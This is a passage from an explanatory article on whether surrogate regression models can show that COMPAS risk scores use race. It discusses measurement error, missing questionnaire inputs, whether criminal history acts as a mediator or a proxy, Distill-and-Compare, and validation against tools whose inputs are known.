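Northpointe also raised a stronger objection, about how Rudin and colleagues checked that they had removed the whole effect of age. They had subtracted an estimate of that effect from the scores and tried to predict the remainder with and without age. Northpointe pointed out that the models "without age" still included age at first arrest. Rudin and colleagues replied that they found no sign that the score depended on that variable. This does not fully answer the objection, because a surrogate can use age at first arrest as a stand-in for current age whether or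 not COMPAS uses it, just as a surrogate can use race as a stand-in for a driving licence.

### Errors in recorded criminal history

The tool in the earlier example adds 0.2 points per prior arrest, and the groups differ by an average of two arrests. In this version, the outsider has arrest records, but they contain errors. Within each racial group, 30 percent of the variation in recorded arrests comes from these errors, and the rest reflects real differences. The errors average zero in both groups, so the recorded gap is still two arrests.

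The noise weakens the link between recorded arrests and scores. Someone with an unusually high recorded count is likely to have had errors in that direction, so their actual count, and with it their score, is usually less extreme. Within each group, the score therefore rises by only 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 points per recorded arrest. The surrogate attributes 0.14 × 2 = 0.28 points of the gap to arrests and leaves 0.12 for race:

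$$0.4 - (0.14 \times 2) = 0.12$$

Goldberger found the same problem in studies of pay, but here it concerns the tool's inputs instead of later arrests. If more arrests are also missing from the records for group A, reducing the recorded gap to 1.5, the race coefficient grows to 0.19.

A large sample does not protect against such a result. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that false positives were most common when samples were large and the control variable was moderately reliable, with error rates approaching 100 percent in some cases. A bigger sample makes the estimate of the leftover 0.12 more precise, so it looks more convincing. A formula in *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* shows that adjusting for a very unreliable control variable hardly changes the estimate.

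*Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* found that an artefact was behind some researchers' suggestion that better measurement does not always increase the benefit of adjustment. More accurate records should therefore shrink a race effect that comes from measurement error.

The Broward records are certainly noisy, although nobody has measured how noisy. COMPAS counts past arrests, but Rudin and colleagues counted charges because the arrest data lacked the legal codes they needed to identify violent offences. After Northpointe pointed this out, the researchers repeated part of the analysis with arrests. Their rejoinder reports a somewhat clearer relationship between criminal history and the lowest general scores, as you would expect if charges had been a noisy substitute for arrests. The probation records also show some people starting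 probation twice in a row with no end in between, so the researchers had to guess whether certain offences fell within a probation period.

COMPAS may also have received wrong inputs. Rudin and colleagues list people with long records and very low scores for violent recidivism, including one with 22 prior arrests, 40 prior charges and the lowest possible score. They argue that such scores should be impossible unless someone entered the wrong inputs or COMPAS left some out. If a clerk typed 2 instead of 22, the tool calculated the score from 2. Even an accurate public record would then be a poor measure of the tool's input, so controlling for it would not remove all of the input's effect.

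The rerun of ProPublica's regression is weak evidence for the same effect. Rudin and colleagues reprocessed the raw records and got a coefficient of 0.155 for each prior, compared with ProPublica's 0.269, and a race coefficient of 0.521, compared with 0.477. Noisier records would lower the coefficient for priors and raise the one for race. But the two analyses also use different samples and count priors differently, and their race coefficients differ by less than the standard error of either.

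Errors in the race data also matter. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) used pricing data to compare reported race with race estimated from names and addresses. In regressions with controls, using estimated race made some gaps larger and others smaller. ProPublica had the sheriff's classifications, so it did not need to estimate race, but those classifications may not match how defendants describe themselves.

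### Answers missing from the public file

The 22 unseen questionnaire items are about work, education and substance abuse. The work and education items include school grades, suspensions, whether the person has a job, and how hard it would be for them to find one that pays above minimum wage. The substance abuse items cover past treatment and whether the person was using drugs at the time of the offence.

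The omitted-variable formula gives a rough idea of how much the questionnaire answers missing from ProPublica's regression would have to differ by race to explain its race coefficient of 0.477. The calculation treats those answers as a single combined number. If an increase of one standard deviation in that number adds 1 to the log odds of a higher score, Black and white defendants would have to differ on it by about half a standard deviation, after adjustment for the variables in the regression. If the same increase adds only 0.5, they would have to differ by almost a whole standard deviation. A difference of half a standard deviation would not be surprising for employment and schooling, but no public data show the actual difference in Broward.

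*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, 2018) recommends a check of this kind as the last step in measuring any disparity, and illustrates the method with 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City. The check shows how strong the influence of the missing answers would have to be, but not what those answers are. Readers can then compare that strength with what they know about the defendants.

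A race effect that comes from these answers would be misleading evidence of direct use, because the tool would give two people with the same answers the same score whatever their race. It could still be a sign of proxy use. If answers about work and schooling are strongly associated with race and raise the scores of Black defendants, then COMPAS depends on race through them, and ProPublica's coefficient reflects that dependence. But an effect that comes from the age bands, and disappears when the analyst enters exact age, is not evidence that work, schooling or any other input acts as a proxy for race.

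### How each explanation would show in the data

These examples don't prove that the race effect in the COMPAS scores is spurious, because a tool that did add points for race could produce the same coefficient. An analyst has to look for signs of each explanation.

If the age bands produce the race effect, the race coefficient should shrink when exact age replaces them, and Black and white defendants of the same age in years, with similar records, should have similar scores. The public file has exact ages, so anyone can test this. An analyst can also treat each number of priors as its own category, at least for the lower numbers that many people share, and check whether the race gap remains within categories.

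Errors in the records are harder to detect because the file does not mark them. An analyst can replace the count of priors with a better one, perhaps from another agency, and see whether the race coefficient falls. Another test is to add noise to the records deliberately. In the example with 30 percent noise, adding the same amount again raises the race coefficient from 0.12 to about 0.18. The analyst can repeat this with different amounts and estimate the coefficient without noise by extrapolating from the results. But this requires a good estimate of how much noise the records already had, and it won't correct errors that are more common in one racial group.

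Unseen inputs would make scores vary widely among people of the same race, age and criminal record, as the Broward scores do. After Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve, the criminal history data they had explained little of the remaining variation. Either the missing questionnaire answers strongly affect the scores or the recorded histories differ from the ones COMPAS received. The variation alone cannot show whether those answers differ by race, so an analyst would need the questionnaires to find out. If a race gap remained among people with the same age, questionnaire answers and criminal history as entered into COMPAS, the most likely explanations would be direct use of race or an input that Northpointe has not disclosed.

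## Choosing whether to hold criminal history constant

The tool in the earlier example adds 0.2 points for each prior arrest, and people in group A in that county have two more arrests on average than people in group B. A surrogate without arrest records has a race coefficient of 0.4, which falls to zero when arrests are held constant. Zero is the right coefficient for determining whether the tool adds points for race.

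The gap in arrests could come from policing. Suppose everyone in both groups has committed ten minor offences, but police arrested each member of group A for three of them and each member of group B for only one. The tool then gives members of group A 0.4 points more for the same conduct, and a surrogate that holds arrests constant shows none of this difference. For someone who wants to know whether scores depend on race through policing, 0.4 is the right answer.

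The residual race effect depends on which variables the analyst considers admissible, and people disagree most about criminal history. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, contrast two legal scholars who criticise risk tools. Starr accepts criminal history as a ground for sentencing but objects to employment, education and finances, which have no bearing on blame. Harcourt objects to criminal history itself. They would hold different variables constant, so they could get different race effects from the same scores.

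A tool satisfies *conditional statistical parity* if people who are alike on the admissible variables *W* are equally likely to get a high rating, whatever their race:

$$P(\text{high} \mid R = a, W = w) = P(\text{high} \mid R = b, W = w)$$

This is the requirement of no residual race effect, applied to ratings instead of average scores. The formula doesn't specify which variables belong in *W*. Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, gives criminal history as an example and puts "legitimate" in quotation marks. Fisher and colleagues also have to sort variables into admissible and inadmissible before measuring how much a model relies on race.

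### Confounder, mediator and proxy

Three words come up constantly in this argument. With arrows for influence and a dash for mere correlation, they look like this:

- **Confounder:** race — age → score
- **Mediator:** race → policing → arrest record → score
- **Proxy:** race — arrest record → score, with the record standing in for race

Black defendants in Broward are younger on average, and COMPAS gives younger people higher scores, but being Black does not make anyone younger. Age is therefore a confounder, at least in the loose sense used in discussions of race, and holding it constant removes a distortion. (Strictly, a confounder would have to cause both race and the score.)

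A mediator is a step on the path from race to the score. Holding it constant removes the part of race's influence that passes through it, which is appropriate only if the analyst wants to exclude that part.

A variable is a proxy for race to the extent that it helps predict race, whatever caused the correlation. An arrest record can therefore be both a mediator and a proxy.

An analyst testing whether a tool uses race directly should hold every input constant, including mediators such as criminal history, because a tool that ignores race gives identical scores to people with identical inputs. Holding criminal history constant is contentious only when the question is whether scores depend on race in any way, including indirectly. ProPublica held the number of prior offences constant, so its race coefficient excludes any effect of race that operates through that number. Part of the drop from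 the raw gap of 1.01 to the adjusted 0.477 therefore comes from controlling for criminal history, and Harcourt would presumably count that part as a racial effect.

### Included-variable bias

Omitting a variable that the tool uses can create a race effect in the model. The analyst can also hide a race effect by holding constant something that is correlated with race but is not a good reason for the decision. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), by Jung, Corbett-Davies, Shroff and Goel, calls this second problem included-variable bias. It is a retitled version of the paper on New York police stops.

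The standard example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 case about a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The diploma had little to do with job performance, and Black employees were less likely to have one. The US Supreme Court ruled the requirement illegal because of its effects, whatever the company had intended.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, turn the case into a small model. Half the employees are Black, and half of all employees have a diploma. Only people with a diploma can get a promotion, and their chance of one equals the share of employees with less experience than they have. Let ρ be the correlation between being Black and having a diploma. Then

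$$\text{race effect} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{holding experience and diploma constant} \\ \rho/2 & \text{holding only experience constant} \end{cases}$$

If 70 percent of white employees and 30 percent of Black employees have diplomas, ρ is −0.4. Black employees are then, on average, 20 percentage points less likely to be promoted than white employees with the same experience. A regression that includes the diploma describes the company's rule correctly but does not show this gap.

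US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, which is unjustified harm to a group regardless of intent. Jung and colleagues accept a "kitchen sink" regression, which controls for nearly everything available, as a reasonable first test of disparate treatment, but consider it generally unsuitable for measuring disparate impact.

The 2018 paper shows the difference with simulated police stops based on the New York data. The simulated officers decide whom to frisk without regard to race, so there is no disparate treatment. But their decisions follow risk poorly, so Black and Hispanic pedestrians are frisked more often than white pedestrians who are equally likely to carry a weapon. The true disparities are 1.6 for Black pedestrians and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians, where 1 would mean no disparity. The kitchen-sink regression finds roughly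 equal frisk rates for all three groups.

In the real data, officers frisked 44 percent of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57 percent of the Black pedestrians and 58 percent of the Hispanic pedestrians. The odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for the two minority groups as for white pedestrians, and about 1.2 times as high after the researchers controlled for everything recorded before the frisk. When they controlled only for the estimated chance that a person was carrying a weapon, the disparity was larger than with the full set of controls. Differences in risk could hardly explain it, because the estimated chance was 2.7 percent for white pedestrians and 1.5 percent for Black pedestrians.

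This approach, called risk-adjusted regression, avoids arguments about individual variables because each one matters only as far as it predicts risk. It suits frisks well, since an officer who looks for a weapon either finds one or doesn't. It works less well for COMPAS because the available measure of risk in Broward is a new arrest. If police arrest one group more readily, estimates of risk will contain the same distortion as the criminal records.

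### The case that criminal history stands in for race

Harcourt (2010), in *Risk as a Proxy for Race*, warned that risk tools would significantly worsen racial disparities in prisons, even when reformers adopted them for progressive ends. He argues that risk has come to mean little more than prior criminal history, which has become a proxy for race. His preferred reform is to send fewer people to prison. Criminal history also affects sentences when no risk tool is used. The Sentencing Project, an advocacy group, reports in *Re-Punished for the Past* (2026) that sentencing guidelines greatly lengthen sentences for people with prior convictions, and that the effect is larger for African Americans.

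Most of the evidence that records are misleading concerns minor offences. Mayson notes that Black and white people use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it much more often. The same appears to be true of drug arrests overall. For a group of common misdemeanours, the Black arrest rate has stayed around 1.7 times the white rate since 1980. That ratio is weaker evidence because nobody has comparable data on who committed the offences. Mayson also cites a study of young people in three cities that found substantial racial differences in police contact after adjusting for the offences they admitted to.

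In 2017, 45.6 percent of violent offences known to US police led to an arrest, compared with 17.6 percent of property offences. A criminal record therefore reflects both what a person has done and which offences police pursued.

Mayson distinguishes two reasons why one group might have more arrests. Police and witnesses may treat the same conduct differently, which distorts the records, or the groups may commit the offence at different rates. She criticises people on both sides for assuming one of these without saying so. She also does not think dropping inputs correlated with race would solve the problem. If police arrest Black people more often, a tool that accurately predicts arrests will give Black people higher scores whichever inputs it uses.

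Her distinction suggests that some parts of a criminal history may be admissible even if others are not. An analyst could hold past robberies constant but not past marijuana arrests. ProPublica's regression could not do this because it used a single count of prior offences.

### The case that criminal history is mainly a predictor

Skeem and Lowenkamp examined the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people and what help to offer them. The federal courts' administrative office, where Lowenkamp worked, developed the tool. The main analysis covers 33,074 people, although the figure in the abstract is 34,794. The researchers paired each Black person with a white person of the same age, sex and type of offence.

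After matching, Black people had an average score of 7.37 out of 18 and white people 6.23, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.34). Before matching, the averages were 7.65 and 5.79 (*d* = 0.56), so matching on three variables removed roughly two-fifths of the gap. Of the remaining gap, 66 percent came from the criminal history items and 28 percent from employment and education. Criminal history's share is large partly because it accounts for nine of the 18 points.

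To decide whether criminal history is a proxy for race, they used a definition from Kraemer and colleagues. On this definition, a proxy predicts an outcome only because it is correlated with a strong predictor of that outcome. Criminal history would be a proxy for race if race alone predicted new arrests as well as race and criminal history together.

The correlation with a new violent arrest was 0.21 for criminal history and 0.05 for race, in absolute value. Criminal history accounted for about 76 percent of the association between race and violent arrest, and a small but statistically significant association remained. The researchers concluded that criminal history is a mediator and that Harcourt was wrong to call it a proxy.

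This definition of a proxy is much narrower than the everyday one. Harcourt worried that relying on records would put more Black people in prison, which can happen even if records predict arrests far better than race does. But the study shows that a criminal record predicts a person's race poorly, with a correlation of only 0.17 between the two in the matched sample.

The size of the racial gap also depends on how a tool measures criminal history. Skeem and Lowenkamp cite a review of 21 studies that found almost no difference between Black and white people on one criminal history scale (*d* = 0.06). Sentencing guidelines in four jurisdictions produced gaps of 0.19 to 0.29.

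### What the test cannot detect

Suppose people in two groups commit offences at the same rate, but police patrol some neighbourhoods heavily and others lightly. In group A, 60 percent of people live in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods, compared with 40 percent in group B. Everyone in the heavily patrolled neighbourhoods has an arrest record, and half will be arrested again. Nobody in the lightly patrolled neighbourhoods has a record, and 10 percent will be arrested.

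Police then make new arrests of 34 percent of group A and 26 percent of group B. Having a record has a correlation of 0.44 with a new arrest, and race has a correlation of 0.09. Race adds nothing to the prediction once the analyst holds records constant. The test therefore classifies the record as a mediator and not a proxy, although the whole racial difference comes from policing. The record predicts well because it reveals where each person lives, and patrols there will produce more arrests.

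Skeem and Lowenkamp anticipated this objection, which they call "bias predicting bias", and focused on violent arrests to address it, because police have less discretion over violence than over drugs. They also cite survey data in which about 60 percent of robbery victims describe their attackers as Black, a share that matches the arrest figures.

If police had padded Black people's records with arrests that reveal little about violence, Black people should have fewer new violent arrests than white people with similar records. The researchers found no such pattern in their data. Criminal history was the only group of PCRA items for which Black and white people with the same score had similar rates of new arrests. For the other groups, Black people tended to have more new arrests than white people with the same score.

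That is good evidence against heavy padding, provided violent arrests are a fair measure of violence. Mayson takes no position on this, saying she lacks both the data and the expertise to judge. The defence also applies better to the violent COMPAS score than to the general one, which includes the offences where police have the most discretion.

Even a perfectly accurate criminal record could be a mediator, because race could affect it through poverty or poor schooling instead of policing. Whether to hold criminal history constant would still depend on the question being asked.

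### The Broward data with criminal history left out

In *Causal ANOVA Applied to COMPAS*, Xiong and Gao (2026) choose not to hold criminal history constant. They assume a causal diagram in which race, sex and age affect a person's prior offences and current charge, and all five affect whether the person reoffends within two years. They then simulate defendants and redraw each one's race at random. Prior offences and charges change along with race, so the result includes any effect race has through them. By this measure, race explains about 5 percent of the variation in reoffending, sex about 3 percent and age about 13 percent.

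Xiong and Gao add a regression that also omits priors and charges. Among men aged 25 to 45, its coefficient for white men compared with Black men is −0.399, so the white men have about two-thirds the odds of reoffending. They explain that including prior offences would block the path from race through criminal history and understate the total role of race.

The choice makes a big difference in these data. In the regression by Flores and colleagues, the odds ratio for race fell from 1.45 to 1.09 when they added the COMPAS score, which contains criminal history among other things. Someone could argue that race matters a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which figure they cite.

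Xiong and Gao model reoffending rather than the COMPAS score, so despite the paper's title, their results show nothing about how COMPAS works. The results would be the same if Broward County had never used it. Their diagram also has no link between race and age, although Black defendants in the data are younger. The same approach with the score as the outcome, however, would estimate how much scores depend on race overall, including through criminal records.

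### Can anyone vary race alone?

Such a diagram treats race as something that could change while other things stay the same. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) describes an old objection that only things someone could in principle change have well-defined causal effects, and that nobody can assign a person a race.

The legal scholar Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Hu make the more fundamental objection that comparing a Black and a white defendant with the same record, schooling and neighbourhood treats race as whatever remains once these are removed. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises Kohler-Hausmann as arguing that this reduces race to signs such as skin colour. But if race is a social category, unequal policing and schooling are part of what it means to belong to a race. An analyst who holds them fixed has removed much of race itself, and so cannot claim to have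 isolated its effect.

Letting those things vary is also difficult, because race is correlated with so much, going back generations, that it is unclear what an analyst should correct for (*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*, 2022). *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) responds to Kohler-Hausmann by changing race and the variables linked to it together, much as Xiong and Gao do with prior offences. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose what *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) calls "constitutive models", which describe what makes up a social category instead of what it causes.

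Defenders of causal analysis reply that researchers can vary one aspect of race. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) argues that researchers who randomise the names on job applications change the race that an employer perceives. Sen and Wasow similarly describe race as a "bundle of sticks" that researchers can study one at a time. VanderWeele and Robinson suggest asking what would happen if someone changed education or income rather than race. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) insists that researchers first specify what they mean by a racial category.

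These replies work for experiments on employers and could work for police officers, who see the people they arrest, but they help less with a formula, which doesn't perceive anyone. The objection has little bearing on the question of direct use, though, because it is clear what it means to change the entry for race in a program's input. It matters when someone interprets the coefficient on race in a surrogate model as the effect of a defendant's race. An analyst can avoid that claim by reporting only that scores differ between groups who are alike in certain respects. The 2018 paper on New York police stops does this and states that it is not trying to infer a causal effect of race.

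### Reporting more than one set of controls

Since no single set of controls answers every question, an analyst should fit the surrogate several times and publish all the race gaps together:

| Held constant | What the remaining race gap measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The overall difference in scores |
| Age and sex | The difference including everything that runs through criminal history, work and schooling |
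| Age, sex and past violent felonies | The same, minus what runs through the records least open to police discretion |
| Age, sex and full criminal history | The difference between people with the same record |

The analyst should choose these sets before seeing the results, use exact age instead of broad bands, and include the same people every time. Comparing average scores or percentages is also better than comparing logistic coefficients, because adding even an unrelated variable can shift the coefficients.

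If the racial gap in scores is large with only age and sex held constant but disappears once the full criminal record is added, the scores depend on race mainly through criminal history or something closely related to it. In that case, the surrogate model gives no evidence that the tool uses race directly. Whether the dependence is acceptable is a question about policing and punishment. If a gap remains with the full record held constant, it could come from direct use of race, but it could also come from errors in the records or from answers to the tool's questions that are missing from the data.

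## Trying the method on tools whose inputs are known

A surrogate's race effect would be easier to trust if the same method gave the right answer for a tool whose inputs are public. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) ran this check on two tools before turning to COMPAS. They worked as an outsider would, with people's scores, their later outcomes and some of the facts behind the scores, but no way to run the tool on new cases.

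### How Distill-and-Compare works

Distillation means training a simple model to copy the outputs of a complicated one. The method starts with a surrogate fitted to the tool's scores, with race and sex deliberately included. The surrogate is additive, so each variable makes its own contribution to the total:

$$\text{prediction} = h_0 + h_1(\text{age}) + h_2(\text{priors}) + h_3(\text{race}) + \dots$$

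Each *h* is a curve built from many short decision trees. It can bend or jump at any point to fit the data, so the analyst doesn't have to choose age bands or assume a straight line. An extended version adds terms for pairs of variables.

The analyst then fits a second model of the same form, to the same people and variables, but with the real outcome as its target, such as a new arrest. The last step is to subtract one curve from the other for each variable:

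$$\text{difference}_i(x_i) = h_i^{\text{score}}(x_i) - h_i^{\text{outcome}}(x_i)$$

A positive difference means that value is associated with more risk in the scores than in the outcomes. Tan and colleagues refitted both models on many subsets of the data to get a confidence interval for each difference.

Subtraction only makes sense if scores and outcomes are on comparable scales. One score the researchers studied was nearly unrelated to outcomes below 350 points but rose steeply with them above that, so they transformed it to have a straight-line relationship with the log odds of the outcome, which COMPAS scores already had.

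### Two tools with known inputs

Goel, Rao and Shroff had proposed a simple score for the chance that a pedestrian stopped by New York police has a weapon:

$$S = 3\,(\text{suspicious object}) + 1\,(\text{sight or sound of crime}) + 1\,(\text{bulge in clothing})$$

Tan and colleagues computed the score for 126,457 stops from 2012 and fitted a surrogate with 40 variables. The surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other variable a weight of zero. This was an easy test, because the score is itself additive and contains no noise. An ordinary linear regression also reproduces the score exactly.

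The second tool is closer to the COMPAS dispute. The Chicago Police Department scored people on their chance of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. Its public file has 16 variables. The department says that the score uses eight of them and stresses that race and sex are not among them. Tan and colleagues gave the surrogate all 16, and it assigned importance to the eight listed variables and none to the others. The outcome model assigned importance to the unused variables too, so they contained information about shootings that the scores did not reflect.

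The surrogate could fit the scores without using race because the file contained all the real inputs, as in the earlier example of the outsider with licence data. It was also flexible enough to come close to the scores, with a typical error of 17 points on a scale of 0 to 500. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and can represent interactions between variables, had a typical error of 14. The additive surrogate therefore missed some of the pattern in the scores, but this did not produce a race effect.

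The Chicago check relies on the department's description of its tool, because Tan and colleagues did not have the code. It also covers only direct use of race, not indirect dependence through arrest records or other proxies.

### The race curve for COMPAS

For COMPAS, the surrogate and the outcome model estimated similar effects for prior offences over most of the range, but the surrogate put African Americans at higher risk, and white defendants at lower risk, than the outcome model did. Tan and colleagues warn that the outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination. If so, the outcome model overstates Black people's risk, and the excess in the scores is larger than this comparison shows.

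Comparing the scores with outcomes does not solve the problem of missing inputs. Let Δ be the racial gap in a missing input after adjustment for the other variables. The tool gives this input a weight of β_S, while its real effect on the outcome is β_O. Let τ be the points that the tool adds for race itself, and ρ the effect of race on the outcome once every input is known. Omitting the input biases both models, and the difference between their race effects is roughly

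$$(\tau - \rho) + (\beta_S - \beta_O)\Delta$$

The biases cancel only if the tool gives the missing input the weight that outcomes justify. Suppose τ and ρ are both zero, Δ is 0.5, β_S is 1 and β_O is 0.4. The difference is then 0.3, even though the tool never receives race.

The COMPAS result for sex is another reason for caution. The surrogate gave women higher risk than men, while the outcome model gave women lower risk, yet sex is not in Northpointe's published lists of inputs. The missing answers could explain this, or the company may rank women only against other women when it converts raw scores to deciles.

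The surrogate also gave 18- and 19-year-olds low risk, while both age curves that Rudin and colleagues recovered are highest at the youngest ages. Only 3 percent of the people in the file are between 18 and 20, so the estimate is uncertain. Tan and colleagues suggest that COMPAS may handle interactions between youth and other variables badly. Answers missing from the file could also explain the low estimate, for instance if few teenagers have a history of drug treatment.

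### Testing for missing inputs

Tan and colleagues devised a test for whether a file lacks important inputs. If the tool uses an input that is missing from the file and that also predicts outcomes, the surrogate and the outcome model should make their largest errors about the same people, so their errors should be positively correlated.

Suppose a tool adds three points for people without a job, and the file does not record employment. One person in ten has no job. Of these people, 60 percent have a new arrest, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. Nothing else affects scores or arrests. The surrogate adds 0.3 points for everybody, so it is off by 2.7 points for people without a job and by 0.3 for the rest. The outcome model predicts a 24 percent chance of arrest for everybody, and its average error is 0.55 for people without a job and 0.34 for the rest. The correlation between the two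 models' errors is only 0.28, even though having no job triples the risk of a new arrest, because chance largely determines whether any one person has one.

Tan and colleagues calculated three kinds of correlation for four tools. Pearson's measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's compare rankings. The fourth tool is the credit score of Lending Club, an online lender. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals, and the combined row shows the outer limits of the two intervals it combines.

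| Tool | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.10 to 0.13 | 0.10 to 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.10 |
| Chicago Police | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Lending Club and stop-and-frisk | 0.00 to 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.01 |

For Lending Club and stop-and-frisk, every interval includes zero. The Chicago intervals include zero or come very close to it, so Tan and colleagues saw little evidence of a missing input. The COMPAS intervals are all clearly above zero, so the researchers concluded that the ProPublica data probably lack key inputs.

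The surrogates' errors support that conclusion. No model of the COMPAS scores, whether linear, additive or a random forest, had a typical error much below 2 points on the ten-point scale. Adding about 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and training on 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1, so a shortage of people was not the main problem.

The test can miss an input that affects scores but does not predict outcomes, because its absence causes errors in only one of the two models. A low correlation therefore does not prove that a file is complete. The test can also give a false alarm if both models misrepresent the same variable, although this is unlikely for COMPAS because the more flexible random forest did no better. The public COMPAS file was already known to lack the questionnaire answers on work, education and drugs. The test's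 result fits this, which is some reason to trust the test for tools with no published list of inputs.

### Whether the Chicago result carries over to COMPAS

Rudin and colleagues think that Tan and colleagues probably chose the right form of model for COMPAS, but call the analysis "not valid" because so many inputs are unmeasured. They were partly criticizing this surrogate when they objected that a fitted age curve also picks up unseen answers. They write that the real effects of the measured variables "may be totally different".

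The Chicago result does not answer this criticism. It shows that a surrogate can give race no effect when the real inputs are available, but in Broward they are not. An analyst could approximate the Broward case with the Chicago file by hiding some of the eight real inputs, refitting the surrogate and checking whether race then has an effect. Tan and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

"Not valid" is too strong if the aim is only to describe the scores, because the surrogate can still estimate a residual race effect. The criticism is right about inferring how COMPAS works. Tan and colleagues are cautious about that inference. They list missing inputs among the possible reasons for a difference between the two models, and say they cannot tell which reason is correct without further testing.

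### Later checks against known models

Much of the later work tests surrogates of models that researchers built themselves. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues simulated 50,000 cases from a known formula and added two variables that had no effect. They trained a neural network on the cases and fitted an additive surrogate to it. The surrogate gave the two useless variables approximately zero importance, even when the formula included interactions, which distorted some of the other variables' curves. But the useless variables were unrelated to the real inputs, unlike race in the Broward data.

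They also trained a network on pneumonia data in which measurements such as breathing rate were grouped into broad bands. The surrogate received only the exact measurements, yet its curves had steps at the edges of the bands. A flexible surrogate can therefore recover the shape of an effect when it has the right input.

Strong correlation between inputs makes the results harder to interpret. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2023) used bicycle rental records that included both the temperature and how warm it felt, which had a correlation of 0.988. They doubled the number of rentals whenever the actual temperature was between 15 and 18, retrained a neural network and fitted a surrogate to it. A bump appeared in the surrogate's curves for both variables. The network may have used both, so the surrogate was not necessarily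 wrong, but its curves would still mislead anyone trying to find out which variable had caused the increase in rentals.

An explanation of a model can be wrong even when researchers can query the model freely. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested methods for estimating how much each variable contributes to a model's output. They trained additive models on several datasets, including the COMPAS data, so that they knew the true contributions. On the COMPAS data, a method called SHAP was almost exactly right. LIME, which approximates the model around each case with a small linear one, had an error of 0.06 for one model and 0.78 for another, on a measure where 0 is perfect agreement. Across the datasets, methods that predicted a model's output accurately did not always identify the contributions correctly.

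Two recent papers also distinguish between matching a model's outputs and explaining them correctly. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared 11 language models on 3,270 yes-or-no questions, deleting one sentence at a time to see which ones affected the answer. For the typical pair, one model's answers accounted for 72 percent of the variation in the other's, while the effects of deleting sentences in one accounted for 45 percent of the variation in those effects in the other. The gap narrowed, and could reverse, when both models were right. These models were not fitted to one another, so the evidence about surrogates like ProPublica's is indirect. *Faithful to What?* (2025) found that linear surrogates could closely match a neural network's outputs and still miss the patterns that made the network accurate.

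More encouragingly, *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) reports an experiment that added a price variable with a known effect. The effects estimated from a surrogate correlated at 0.961 with the true ones, though interactions between variables remained a problem.

In at least one recent study, a surrogate that includes race provides good evidence of direct use. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026), Han, Kim and colleagues asked three older language models to estimate kidney function for 20,000 simulated patients, each described by age, sex, race and blood creatinine. They then fitted a regression to the estimates, using the same form as a standard medical formula. For otherwise identical patients, describing the patient as Black instead of white raised the estimate by 15.3 percent for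 GPT-4, 22.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.8 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A 2009 formula that doctors have since abandoned raised it by 15.9 percent.

Han and colleagues could draw this conclusion because they wrote the descriptions themselves. No patient had an unrecorded job history or drug problem that a model could have taken into account. They also drew each characteristic at random, so race was not a stand-in for age or creatinine. Even a regression whose form was slightly wrong would therefore have been unlikely to attribute the effects of age or creatinine to race.

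## Comparing models of the scores with and without race

The kidney experiment could isolate the effect of race because the researchers wrote the patients' descriptions themselves. An outsider studying COMPAS has only the scores of real people, but can still check whether adding race to a model that already includes age and criminal history helps to predict those scores.

The outsider divides the people in the file into two parts and uses the first to fit two surrogates, one with race and one without. Both should be flexible enough to capture the effect of age, so that race does not seem important just because it corrects for a poor fit to age. The outsider then compares the surrogates' errors on the second part, because a flexible model also fits accidental patterns in the data used to fit it, and an extra variable gives it more of them to fit. If race adds no information about the scores,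 the two surrogates should have about the same error.

The usual measure is the root mean square error, or RMSE, which is the square root of the average squared error. Lower is better.

### The results for COMPAS

Rudin and colleagues ran this comparison on the raw scores after subtracting their age curve. If the missing answers about work, education and drugs correlate as closely with race as the researchers expected, including race should improve the predictions by partly standing in for those answers.

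They used four kinds of model: a linear regression, a random forest, boosting (which builds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) and a support vector machine, which can also fit curved relationships. Every model included age, age at first arrest and the criminal history items that the researchers could compute for that score. The table gives the RMSE in raw-score points.

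| Model | General, without race | General, with race | Violent, without race | Violent, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosting | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Including race reduces the error in all eight comparisons, by between 1.7 and 3.2 percent, so Rudin and colleagues' statement that it "does not improve prediction accuracy" is not strictly correct. Such consistent improvement would be unlikely if race were useless for prediction, although the comparisons share the same people and so are not independent.

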